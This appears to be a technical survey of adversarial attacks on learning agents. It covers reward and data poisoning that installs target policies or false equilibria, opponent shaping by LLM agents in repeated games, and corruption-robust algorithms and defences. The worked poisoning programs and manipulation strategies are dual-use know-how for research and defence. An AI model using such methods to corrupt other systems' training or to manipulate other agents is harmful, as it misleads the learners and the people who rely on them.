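None of those grid attacks altered a reward, and altering rewards wouldn't have changed the victim's route. During training, the reward affects later actions through the learning update. Once the updates stop, the reward has no influence on a policy that depends only on the current state. In the three-cell corridor, an agent that has finished learning will keep stepping right even if an attacker subtracts 1 from its reward every time it reaches the goal.

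In the attacker's MDP, replacing the reward r doesn't affect the next state, which still depends only on the state and the action, so a victim without memory behaves exactly as before. The attack can still succeed, because McMahan and colleagues count the rewards the victim receives after any changes. If the attacker may cut each reward by up to 1, it can lower the victim's discounted return by 1/(1 − γ) without changing any of the victim's actions. This harms the victim if the rewards are payments that the attacker is stealing, but if they are measurements of how well the victim is doing its task, its actual performance is unchanged.

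The exception is a policy that takes past rewards as an input, like the frozen networks in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, which read a record of their own play. In one test, such a network had 500 rounds to find the best of five options with unknown average rewards. Its regret, measured in true rewards, averaged 11.5 with uncorrupted rewards and 59.4 when an attacker trained against it could corrupt 40% of them. The regret of Thompson sampling, a standard learning algorithm, rose from 8.7 to 94.3 under attacks designed for it. The frozen network is vulnerable in the same way as an ordinary learner because the rewards it reads change its later choices, as a learning update would.

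The proposed defence also aims for a Nash equilibrium, between a network that learns to identify the best action and attackers that learn to lower its true return. Training them against each other reduced the network's regret under attack to about 24 but slightly raised its regret on honest rewards, to 13.0.

### Steering a learner through play

A player can also influence what another player learns without falsifying rewards or anything else. Suppose the row player in the two-by-two game always best-responds to the last column it saw, playing row 1 after column 1 and row 2 after column 2. If the column player alternates between the columns, the row player picks the wrong row every time and loses 1 a round. Each move by the column player wins the current round and also sets up the row player's next mistake. If the column player had stuck to one column, the row player would have earned 2 or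 1 a round, depending on the column.

Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes it as using the fact that agents' actions affect others' rewards and observations and so, through learning, their later behaviour. A shaper is an ordinary player by the first three rows of the comparison table, but it targets the other agent's learning process, as a poisoner does.

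Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the first well-known method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other player's parameters θ₂ as fixed. LOLA assumes that the other player is about to take a learning step, and instead raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

where α is the size of that step and V₂ is the other player's return. Because the step depends on θ₁, the shaper can choose θ₁ partly for its effect on what the other player learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learn to play tit-for-tat, whereas ordinary learners end up defecting. As Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) recount in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, however, LOLA has to know the other player's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives, and looks only one update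 ahead.

A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, avoids predicting the update. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which for two players is

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] A₂(t)

The advantage Aᵢ(t) is how much better player i can expect to do after the actions at step t than it does on average from that state. The sum runs over all earlier steps k, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Player 1 learns a form of reciprocity, much like tit-for-tat. If the game has gone better than expected for player 1, the bracket is positive and it learns to favour actions that help player 2, whereas if the game has gone worse, it learns to favour actions that hurt player 2.

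Other methods treat shaping as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. As *Leading the Pack* (2023) explains, the other player updates after every episode, while the shaper updates only after a series of episodes. The shaper therefore learns which behaviour yields the most reward over the other player's entire course of learning. Its problem is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the other player's parameters. The reward poisoner who reads a Q-table faces a similar problem, but the shaper has to infer what the other player has learned and can respond only with legal moves.

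Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this approach on small language models playing repeated two-player games. Each series had five episodes of 20 rounds, and the shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection, but a shaper paired with an ordinary learner steered it into a pattern that the shaper could exploit. Shapers did the same in chicken and in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

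In the standard version of matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, a player who tosses a fair coin every round breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. The shaper could profit only because its opponent kept adjusting to recent play instead of settling on random play.

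## What happens when an outsider corrupts the rewards of agents in a game?

An attacker who corrupts the rewards of a single learner has to make the target policy look better than every alternative. A Markov decision process always has a best policy, so a victim that learns well will then adopt the target. Agents in a game look for an equilibrium instead, and a game may have several.

The two drivers at the crossing illustrate the difficulty. The row driver's payoff comes first in each cell:

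| | Wait | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a poisoner wants the row driver to go and the column driver to wait. This is already an equilibrium, but the drivers may settle on the one where the column driver goes and the row driver waits, so the poisoner has to get rid of the other equilibria.

The smallest change that works is to lower the column driver's payoff of 7 to just under 6. Waiting is then better for the column driver whatever the row driver does, so the row driver's best reply is to go, and this is the only equilibrium. The change is slightly more than 1, but it succeeds only if the row driver can infer or learn that the other will wait. To avoid relying on this, a poisoner must also raise the row driver's payoff from 0 to just above 2 when both drivers go. Going is then better for the row driver in every case, and the total change is slightly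 more than 3.

### Making the target dominant

An action is dominant if it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wu, McMahan and colleagues study a poisoner who edits every agent's rewards in a stored data set so that each target action becomes dominant. The poisoner doesn't need to know how the agents learn, and assumes only that they will play dominant actions if they have them.

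For a game with one state and one step, the poisoner replaces the recorded rewards r⁰ with new ones, r, by solving this problem:

minimise Σ |r − r⁰| subject to

Rᵢ(aᵢ†, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι for every agent i, every a₋ᵢ and every aᵢ other than aᵢ†

−b ≤ r ≤ b for every recorded reward

Here aᵢ† is agent i's target action, a₋ᵢ is a list of the other agents' actions, and Rᵢ is the average of agent i's altered rewards for a given joint action. The margin ι is a small positive number, and b is the largest reward allowed. This is a linear program, and it has a solution whenever ι is at most 2b, because the poisoner can record b for every target action and −b for every other action. In games with several steps, Q-values replace average rewards, and the program computes them backwards from the last step.

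Some learners allow for sampling error by treating each average reward as uncertain by up to ρ. The poisoner must then make the lowest plausible value of the target action exceed the highest plausible value of every other action by ι. Wu and colleagues show that the poisoner's problem is still a linear program. They also show that the data must include every joint action in every state and at every step, since otherwise some learners can resist the attack.

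Attacking the agents one at a time, as if each were a lone learner, can waste effort. Their example is this game:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 earns each player 1 more than action 2, whatever the other player does. A poisoner who wants both to play action 1 doesn't have to change anything.

But suppose the data set contains one round in which both played action 1, one in which both played action 2, and nine rounds of each of the two mismatched combinations. A player who looks only at its own actions sees an average reward of 1.2 for action 1 and 1.8 for action 2. Action 1 looks worse because it mostly coincided with the other player's action 2, which lowers both players' rewards. A poisoner using a single-learner attack would have to close this gap of 0.6 over ten records for each player, changing the rewards by at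 least 12 in total.

The poisoner can avoid changing the rewards only if the players take each other's actions into account. Two learners that ignored each other would choose action 2 from the unaltered data, so the poisoner would have to change the rewards.

### The cost of dominance

To estimate the cost of an attack, Wu and colleagues calculate a "dominance gap" for each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions. The gap is the increase in the target action's reward that would make it exceed the best alternative's by ι. At the crossing, the row driver has a gap of 2 + ι when the column driver goes, and the column driver has a gap of 1 + ι when the row driver waits. With one record of each joint action, closing both gaps costs 3 + 2ι.

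The number of possible gaps grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of n agents has A actions, each faces A^(n−1) combinations of the others' actions. The worst data sets have a large gap for every one of them, and poisoning them costs at least

N H |S| n A^(n−1) (2b + 2ρ + ι)

where N is the smallest number of records for any joint action in any state and step, H is the number of steps and |S| is the number of states. With two actions each, two agents have 4 gaps per state and step, while 20 agents have about 10 million.

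However, the data set grows even faster because it must include every joint action, which requires at least nAⁿ rewards per state and step. If every joint action appears equally often, the lower bound is roughly 2b/A per recorded reward, however many agents there are. With 20 agents, the attack is more likely to fail because nobody has a data set that covers every joint action.

### A false Nash equilibrium

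The poisoner can succeed with smaller changes to the data if it assumes more about its victims. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) assume that two players of a zero-sum game will compute a Nash equilibrium from the data. The poisoner wants a particular pair of actions to be the only equilibrium.

In a one-step zero-sum game, a pair of actions is the only equilibrium exactly when its payoff to the row player is strictly the highest in its column and strictly the lowest in its row. The row player, who wants a high payoff, then loses by changing rows, and the column player, who wants a low one, loses by changing columns. No second equilibrium can exist, because one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another would also form an equilibrium. At least one player would then have a second best reply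 to the other's action in the original pair, which the strict inequalities rule out. Wu and colleagues print these inequalities the wrong way round for a maximising row player, but their worked examples use the right direction.

The poisoner therefore has to correct only one row and one column of the matrix, and the data need to cover only those entries. In a game with several states, the same condition must hold for the matrix of Q-values at every state and step.

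In the two-by-two game from earlier, row 1 gives the row player 2 and −1, and row 2 gives −1 and 1. Suppose the poisoner targets row 2 and column 2, where the payoff is 1. This is already the highest payoff in its column, but it also needs to be the lowest in its row, and the other entry there is −1. Raising that entry to 1 + ι makes the target the only equilibrium, which requires a change of 2 + ι to each record of the entry. If there is one record per entry, making both target actions dominant would require a total change of 3 + ι, because the entry would have to rise to 2 + ι for row 2 to also beat row 1 against column 1.

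This attack raises the row player's true reward from 0.2 a round in the honest equilibrium to 1, and raises the column player's loss from 0.2 to 1. The column player believes it would lose 1 + ι by switching to column 1, when it would in fact win 1. As long as both players keep to the target, they never see the outcome with the false payoff, so they don't discover the mistake. But if the column player ever tries column 1, the row player loses 1 a round for as long as it keeps playing row 2.

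Wu and colleagues also made "both play rock" the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. With a margin of 0.01 and one record per entry, their program changed two payoffs, by a total of 2.02, so that paper appeared to lose narrowly to rock for both players. In matching pennies with randomly generated rewards, making the target the only equilibrium required about half as much change as making it dominant.

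This method can install only pure strategies. The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium shift with any small change in the payoffs, so the poisoner can't guarantee a particular mixed equilibrium unless it knows exactly what payoffs the victims will estimate.

A limited set of possible rewards can also stop the poisoner. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) require every altered payoff to come from a fixed list, such as −1, 0 and 1 for a loss, a tie and a win. An attack that used other values might be easy to spot. In a zero-sum game, the payoff at a strict equilibrium must be higher than the others in its column and lower than the others in its row. The list therefore needs at least three values, so an attacker cannot create a strict equilibrium in a game that players can only win or lose. Making the target dominant in a general-sum game takes only two values.

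### Agents that are still learning

An online poisoner changes the payoffs while the agents play. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) consider agents whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Their poisoner leaves the payoffs of the target outcome alone and changes the others so that every agent's target action is dominant. The agents therefore receive altered payoffs only in rounds when some agent departs from the target, and the total change grows only as fast as their regret, as it does against a single learner.

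The design needs room on both sides of the target's true payoffs. If one of those payoffs is already at the limit of the allowed range, Ma and colleagues use false payoffs that change over time. These clearly favour the target at first, then move towards its true payoffs slowly enough that the agents still learn the target. The total change to the payoffs the agents receive still grows more slowly than T.

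This game has only one state. In games with several, an agent that departs from the target may also reach a better state, and the poisoner may be unable to make up for that. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two agents and two steps. Both agents always receive the same reward:

| State | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
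|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Poor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rich | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If both agents defect at the start, the next state is poor with probability 0.9 and rich with probability 0.1. After any other pair of actions, these probabilities are reversed. The attacker wants both agents to defect in every state and must keep rewards between 0 and 1. To limit its total interference, it must also leave the rewards unchanged whenever both agents defect.

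Changing only the rewards doesn't work. An agent that follows the target earns 0.2 at the start and 0.18 on average at the second step, or 0.38 in total. If it cooperates at the start instead, the attacker can cut its first reward to 0 but no lower. The agent then probably reaches the rich state, where defecting earns 0.9, so it still earns 0.82 on average.

Changing only the actions doesn't work either. When an agent cooperates in the poor state, the attacker can secretly substitute other actions, but every pair of actions there gives a reward of at least 0.1, which is what the target gives, so the attacker can at best create a tie.

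A mixed attack, which changes both actions and rewards, succeeds when the attacker applies Rangi and colleagues' single-learner method to every agent. The attacker replaces each wrong action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. A wrong choice then has no effect on the next state and only loses the agent its reward for that step. Liu and Lai prove that m agents, each with regret of at most R, pick wrong actions at most mR/r times in total, where r is the smallest reward that the target policy gives any agent. The attacker's total manipulation is at most twice that number. The attacker needs to know only the target policy, not the game or the learning algorithms.

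In simulations of this game, the cost of the mixed attack grew more slowly than the number of episodes, while the costs of the reward-only and action-only attacks grew in proportion to it. All three attacks worked when the target was to cooperate except in the rich state. For that target, every state has some pair of actions that is worse for both agents, which an action-only attacker can use as a punishment. The attacker imposes that pair with probability 1/4 if one agent departs from the target and with probability 1/2 if both do.

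The mixed attack requires much more access than falsifying a data set, because the attacker has to control the agents' actions as well as the rewards they receive.

### Corrupting a single agent

All these attackers can alter every agent's rewards. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* that corrupting one agent's rewards can be enough. They study strongly monotone games, in which agents choose from a continuous range of actions. Roughly, each agent's payoff has a single peak in its own action, and the agents affect one another weakly enough that the game has only one equilibrium. Each agent sees only its own payoff.

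A market with two firms illustrates the attack. The firms produce quantities x₁ and x₂ at no cost, and both sell at a price of 12 − x₁ − x₂. Firm 1's best response is 6 − x₂/2, and firm 2's is 6 − x₁/2. In equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16.

The attacker wants firm 1 to produce 1.5 less than its best response. It reports the profit that firm 1 would have made by producing 1.5 more than it did, minus a correction that depends only on firm 2's output. Firm 1's reported profit then peaks at an output of 4.5 − x₂/2. Firm 2 responds by producing more, and the firms settle at outputs of 2 and 5. Firm 1 earns 10 and firm 2 earns 25, though the attacker has not falsified firm 2's profits.

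The attacker chooses the correction so that the reported profit equals the true profit at the false peak. When firm 1 produces 2 and firm 2 produces 5, the attacker reports firm 1's true profit of 10. If firm 1 produces 2.1 instead, it truly earns 10.29, but the attacker reports 9.99. The correction therefore shrinks as firm 1 settles at the false peak.

This is why the total corruption can grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose that, without an attack, the learners' average squared distance from equilibrium shrinks like t^(−2α). Yao and colleagues prove that the total corruption over T rounds is at most of order T^(1−2α/3). The best possible α in these games is 1/4, which gives T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, this bound is 100,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 630,000 for slower learners with α = 0.05. Fast learners need less corruption because they soon reach the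 point where the attacker can report the truth.

Learning more slowly can therefore protect the agents. Yao and colleagues show that one of the fastest algorithms for these games still reaches the true equilibrium when its step sizes are set to give a rate of α and the total corruption grows more slowly than T^(1−α). That limit is T^0.75 at the algorithm's fastest rate, α = 0.25, and T^0.95 when α is 0.05. Nobody knows what the best attack or the best algorithm could achieve when the total corruption is between T^(1−α) and T^(1−2α/3).

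In tests on simulated markets with 10, 50 and 100 firms, the attack moved the firms away from equilibrium every time, but less far in larger markets. The attacker has to know the victim's entire payoff function. It also has only approximate control over where the other agents end up, except in simple games such as these markets.

A rival can achieve a similar effect without falsifying anything. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) considers a victim that learns by making small random changes to its action and observing the effect on its cost. The deceiver is another player who receives a possibly noisy signal about the direction of each change.

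In the two-firm market, suppose firm 2 learns of each of firm 1's experiments as it happens and changes its own output by half as much in the same direction. Whenever firm 1 tries producing more, the price falls further than its own output would explain, so firm 1 underestimates the profit from expanding. Firm 1 settles at a quantity of 3 and firm 2 at 4.5, which raises firm 2's profit from 16 to 20.25 and lowers firm 1's to 13.5. The profits firm 1 observes are real, but it wrongly assumes that firm 2's output is independent of its experiments. Tang and colleagues found that the victim can restore the ordinary equilibrium by redrawing its random change after the leak, or by secretly reversing the change's direction half the time.

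Corrupting one agent's rewards can also affect other agents when there is no game. In federated reinforcement learning, several agents train on the same task and, to protect privacy, send a server their updated policies instead of their raw data. The server combines the policies into one and sends it back. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies an attacker who falsifies what a few of the agents observe, for example by buying a device that takes part in the training and feeding its sensors false signals. The paper reports that a few corrupted agents could ruin the shared policy in a range of simulated control tasks. The honest agents change their policies because the server passes the corruption on to them, whereas firm 2 in the market example changes its output because doing so is profitable. A server can therefore limit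 the damage by giving less weight to policies that perform poorly.

### The same mathematics with good intentions

Someone who wants to help the agents can use the same methods. At the crossing, the drivers would do fairly well if both waited, earning 6 each, but either could then gain 1 by going instead. A city could fine drivers slightly more than 1 for going. Waiting would become dominant, and once both drivers had learned to wait, nobody would pay the fine.

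A poisoner could get the same result by changing each 7 in the drivers' data to just under 6. The drivers would make the same calculation as they do under the fine, but the fine really makes going worse, so they are right to wait. After the poisoning, they wait by mistake, because the real reward for going is still 7. They might still be better off than in the mixed equilibrium, where each earns only about 4.67.

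In economics, mechanism design means designing rules that lead self-interested people to a chosen outcome. Ma and colleagues connect it to their work on game redesign, where a designer might use taxes or subsidies to get everyone to volunteer for a cause that benefits all. They say the mathematical question is the same for a benevolent designer and an attacker. Wu and colleagues relate their 2023 attack to k-implementation, in which an outsider promises payments that make the desired actions dominant. They treat a version of k-implementation as a special case of their own problem where rewards aren't random and the data cover every joint action equally.

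Han and colleagues point out that the players in their problem have no private information, and the designer only sets new payoffs for a fixed set of actions. Most mechanism design is harder because the designer doesn't know what the participants want.

A benevolent designer may also have fewer options than a poisoner. The mediator in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) can give players money but can't fine them. A fixed total budget can't guarantee success, but one that grows more slowly than the number of rounds can, so the average payment per round can fall towards zero. This works only if the target is already an equilibrium. Yao and colleagues note that steering players to any other outcome this way costs a total proportional to the number of rounds. To keep both drivers waiting, for example, the mediator would have to pay each of them at least 1 every time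 they met.

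## What can a learner guarantee against each kind of adversary?

Suppose a learner chooses between two options a million times. Option A gives a reward of 1 and option B gives 0, but an attacker swaps the reports, so the learner sees 0 for A and 1 for B. A good learning algorithm soon settles on B. If it tries A in only 1,000 rounds, its regret on the reported rewards is 1,000, but its true total reward is only 1,000 out of a possible million.

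Now suppose the reports are accurate because an opponent really has made A worthless and B worth 1. The same algorithm receives the same numbers, makes the same choices and earns 999,000. Because the data are identical in both cases, a guarantee against false rewards needs an assumption that a guarantee against real rewards doesn't. It must assume something about how the attacker falsifies rewards, such as the limit on each change that underlies the safety threshold for Q-learning.

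### Rewards that change but are real

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among K options in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. In the adversarial version, an opponent may set new rewards for all the options in every round, before seeing the learner's choice. Exp3, a standard algorithm for this problem, is a form of multiplicative weights. To estimate the rewards it can't see, it divides each reward it receives by the probability of picking that option and counts the other options as 0. A reward of 1 from an option it picks a tenth of the time counts as 10, which makes the estimates correct on average. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives the best possible worst-case regret over T rounds as on the order of √(KT). Exp3 achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

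In a matrix game, low regret also secures the minimax value. In the two-by-two game, some row earns at least 0.2 a round against whatever mix of columns the opponent has played. A row player with regret of order √T therefore averages at least 0.2, minus an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. It earns more against weak opponents. For example, its average approaches 1 if the opponent always plays column 2.

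An opponent may also change the rewards of an MDP from one episode to the next. If the transition probabilities stay fixed, the total return of any policy depends only on the average of the reward functions, and a learner can again achieve regret of order √T. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) proves this bound for learners that don't know the transition probabilities and see only the rewards on their own path.

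*Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) gives the best regret bound so far for learners that see the whole reward function after each episode. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, the bound's main term is √(H³SAT). The lower bound, H√(SAT), is smaller by a factor of √H, which is 10 for episodes of 100 steps.

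### Opponents who control the transitions

In a Markov game, the opponent's actions can also change the transitions, which makes competing with the best fixed policy in hindsight infeasible in general. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves this using a game that resembles a combination lock.

The lock has a fixed secret code of H bits. At each of H steps, the learner sees a 0 or a 1 and must answer 0 or 1. The right answer is the next bit of the code, flipped if the learner sees a 1. A single wrong answer loses the high reward at the end. The learner can't detect a mistake before then, because the opponent randomises the bits the learner sees, so they look equally random after right and wrong answers.

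A policy with the right code would open the lock every time, but the learner has to search among 2^H codes. Its regret is at least on the order of the smaller of √(2^H T) and T. With H = 20 steps, it needs about a million episodes before its average regret can start to fall.

Learning would still be hard if the learner in this proof could see the opponent's actions. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that an opponent who remembers the past can reproduce any POMDP, and some POMDPs take exponentially many episodes to learn. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after every episode, the learner can achieve regret of order √T against the best Markov policy, though the computation may still be intractable.

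Learners can, however, compete with the minimax value. Over T episodes, Tian and colleagues' algorithm falls short of it by a total of order T^(2/3) without seeing the opponent's actions. Other algorithms observe those actions and reduce the shortfall to order √T. Over a million episodes, the shortfalls are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that recovers some ability to exploit weak opponents. If the opponent never changes its policy, the algorithm has regret of order √T against the best response. As the opponent changes its policy more, the guarantee gradually weakens towards T^(2/3) against the minimax value.

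Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, determine the lowest regret a learner can guarantee when an adversary chooses new transition probabilities for every episode. Over T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions at each step, this regret is on the order of √((SA)^H T). It grows more slowly than T, but with two states, two actions and 20 steps, the bound falls below T only after about 10¹² episodes. The learner also needs policies that remember earlier states, because those states may reveal which transition probabilities the adversary has chosen.

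Low regret can also be a poor goal if the opponent reacts to the learner. Suppose an agent always defects against tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. From the second round on, the opponent defects too, and the agent earns 1 point a round. The agent has no regret, because defecting is the best reply to the opponent's sequence of moves, but always cooperating would have earned it 3 points a round.

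*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) therefore uses policy regret, which compares how the learner did with how the best fixed policy would have done, given the opponent's responses to that policy. But *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that low policy regret is impossible in general, because an opponent with unlimited memory can punish the learner forever for its first policy. Its algorithms are for opponents who respond only to a fixed number of recent policies.

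### A budget for false rewards

Researchers usually assume that an attacker who falsifies rewards has a limited budget. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this assumption for problems such as click fraud, in which bots mislead the algorithm that chooses which adverts to show. Each option has a fixed average reward, and the attacker alters the rewards reported to the learner. The total corruption C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's reward in that round.

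An algorithm designed for real adversarial rewards already gives some protection against false reports. These reports can change the difference between two options' rewards by at most twice the corruption in that round. The true regret is therefore at most the regret on the reported rewards plus 2C, or about √(KT) + 2C for Exp3. In the swapping example, C equals T, so this bound is useless.

Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the attacker reports 0 for both during the first C rounds. The learner can't tell which option is better during those rounds. Whatever its strategy, in at least one of the two possible cases it picks the worse option at least half the time on average, and so loses at least C/2 on average.

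Specialised algorithms learn faster when most of the data are honest. If the best option's average reward exceeds the next best option's by Δ, regret on honest data over T rounds can grow as slowly as log(T)/Δ. Elimination algorithms achieve this by trying the options in turn and permanently discarding any that look clearly worse. But an attacker who corrupts about log T early rounds can make such an algorithm discard the best option.

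Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of an elimination algorithm, each on a random share of the rounds. A copy that runs in one round out of 1,000 receives about a thousandth of the corruption, so a total corruption of 1,000 barely affects it. It learns slowly, but when it discards an option, the faster copies must discard that option too. The learner doesn't need to know the total corruption, C, because one of the copies will be slow enough to withstand it.

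In their bound, C multiplies the regret on honest data. In the bound for Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARBAR, C instead appears in a separate added term of order KC. BARBAR never permanently discards an option. It works in periods, each roughly four times as long as the last, and tries options less often if they looked worse in the previous period. Because it uses only that period's data to decide, a burst of false rewards at the start has little lasting effect.

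### Corrupted MDPs when C is unknown

An attacker on an MDP may corrupt the transitions as well as the rewards. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives an algorithm for MDPs with finitely many states and actions that achieves regret of order √T + C on the true MDP without knowing C.

Algorithms already existed for a known C. They explore more to allow for the corruption, so they explore more than necessary if C is overestimated and lose their guarantee if it is underestimated. Wei and colleagues run several copies of such an algorithm, each with a different guess for C. For a million episodes, the guesses would be roughly 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. The copy with the lowest guess runs in about half the episodes, the next in a quarter and the next in an eighth. If C is no larger than a copy's guess, that copy should meet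 only about 500 units of corruption.

The algorithm also compares the copies' rewards, adjusted for how often each copy runs. If a copy with a lower guess does clearly worse than one with a higher guess, C is almost certainly above the lowest guess, so the algorithm drops that guess and restarts with the others. The guesses start at √T because a lower one couldn't improve a bound that already contains √T.

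An earlier bound, from *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), includes a C² term. With a million episodes and C = 10,000, that term alone is 100 million, while √T + C is 11,000. If each episode's return lies between 0 and 1, the learner can lose at most a million in total, so the earlier bound guarantees nothing in this case.

A learner can also face real changes in the rewards and corrupted transitions together. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) gives a regret bound of order √T plus the amount of corruption in the transitions. Changes in the rewards don't count as corruption, because the learner aims to do well on the rewards as they change.

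### Which changes count towards C?

These bounds are consistent with the earlier attacks that imposed a target policy with a total change of order √T, because researchers count changes differently in the two literatures. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0.5, and the attacker reports 0 whenever the learner picks A. If the learner picks A in 10,000 of a million rounds, the attacker changes its rewards by 10,000 in total. But C also includes the change the attacker would have made in every other round if the learner had picked A, so C is a million and the bound gives no protection.

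If the learner instead knows a limit on the changes the attacker can make, it can try A more often than the attacker can falsify the result, though its regret grows with the limit. If it doesn't know the limit, it can't do this and also keep its regret near √T on honest data, because a learner with regret that low tries A too rarely for the attacker to run out of changes.

The guarantee also depends on when the attacker decides. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes weak adversaries, who fix the false rewards for all the options in advance, from strong ones, who see the learner's choice first. Against a strong adversary, it proves a regret bound of order √(dT log K) + dC when the true rewards are linear in d features, even if those rewards also change adversarially.

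### Working backwards from poisoned rewards

A learner can do without a budget if it knows how the attacker chooses the false rewards. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change that puts its target policy ahead of every other deterministic policy by a margin ε. They measure the size of the change by its Euclidean norm. The learner sees only the poisoned rewards R̂, but it can work out which true rewards R would have led to them. It then solves

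max over π of min over R of ρ(π, R), subject to Attack(R, π†, ε) = R̂

Here ρ is the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, and π† is the target policy, which the learner can identify because it is the best policy for R̂.

Take one state with two actions, A and B, that truly pay 1 and 0. An attacker who wants B to win by 0.1 moves both rewards by 0.55, so that A appears to pay 0.45 and B appears to pay 0.55. The smallest attack always moves the two rewards by equal amounts in opposite directions. The learner can therefore infer that the true rewards are 0.45 + α for A and 0.55 − α for B, where α is at least 0. If it picks A with probability p, its average reward is

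0.55 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1)

If p is below 1/2, this average falls without limit as α grows. If p is 1/2 or more, the worst case is α = 0, where the average is highest at p = 1/2, so the learner should toss a coin. This earns 0.5 whatever α is. Without the defence, the learner would choose B and earn 0.

The poisoning problem is now a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent who chooses α. In equilibrium, the opponent chooses α = 0.05, which makes both actions worth 0.5, and the learner picks each action with equal probability. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that problems of this kind have a Nash equilibrium in average-reward MDPs where every policy keeps returning to every state. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover these problems directly, because the return isn't linear in the policy's action probabilities. Their proof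 relies on a continuous path of policies between any two policies. No policy on the path does worse than the worse of the two, and the same path works for every reward function.

With many states, the learner looks for actions that would make its return exactly ε lower than the target policy's if it switched to them in a single state. The attacker may have had to change the rewards to make those actions look worse. A linear program then finds the defence policy, whose true return is at least as high as its return under the poisoned rewards. In a chain of four states, the defence policy's true return was 0.03, compared with −0.42 for the target policy and 0.34 for the best policy.

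The learner has to know the transition probabilities and an upper limit on ε. In the two-action example, a learner with a limit of 0.2 tosses a coin. With a limit of 0.05, it would decide that a gap of 0.1 was too wide to be the result of an attack, choose B and earn 0. But a high limit lowers the learner's reward if nobody has attacked. If the true rewards were 0.45 and 0.55, the coin toss would earn 0.05 less per round than the better action. The learner can't tell whether the rewards it sees have been attacked.

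An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it by changing the rewards more. A margin of 0.3 would defeat the limit of 0.2, but the attacker would have to move each reward by 0.65 instead of 0.55. Random noise also makes the exact ties harder to spot. In Banihashem and colleagues' tests, noise added after the attack weakened the defence more than noise added before it, though the defence still worked better than none.

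### Corruption in zero-sum games

Players may also have to find an equilibrium from a stored data set that an attacker has partly corrupted. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) shows how the achievable accuracy depends on the fraction corrupted and the actions covered. Coverage matters because an attacker can target rare records. If only 1% of the data show a certain pair of actions, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can replace all the evidence about that pair. Under mild structural assumptions, the paper's method achieves the best possible dependence on the corrupted fraction even in the hardest case, where only the uncorrupted data are guaranteed to provide minimal coverage. Corruption during online play remains an open problem in the paper.

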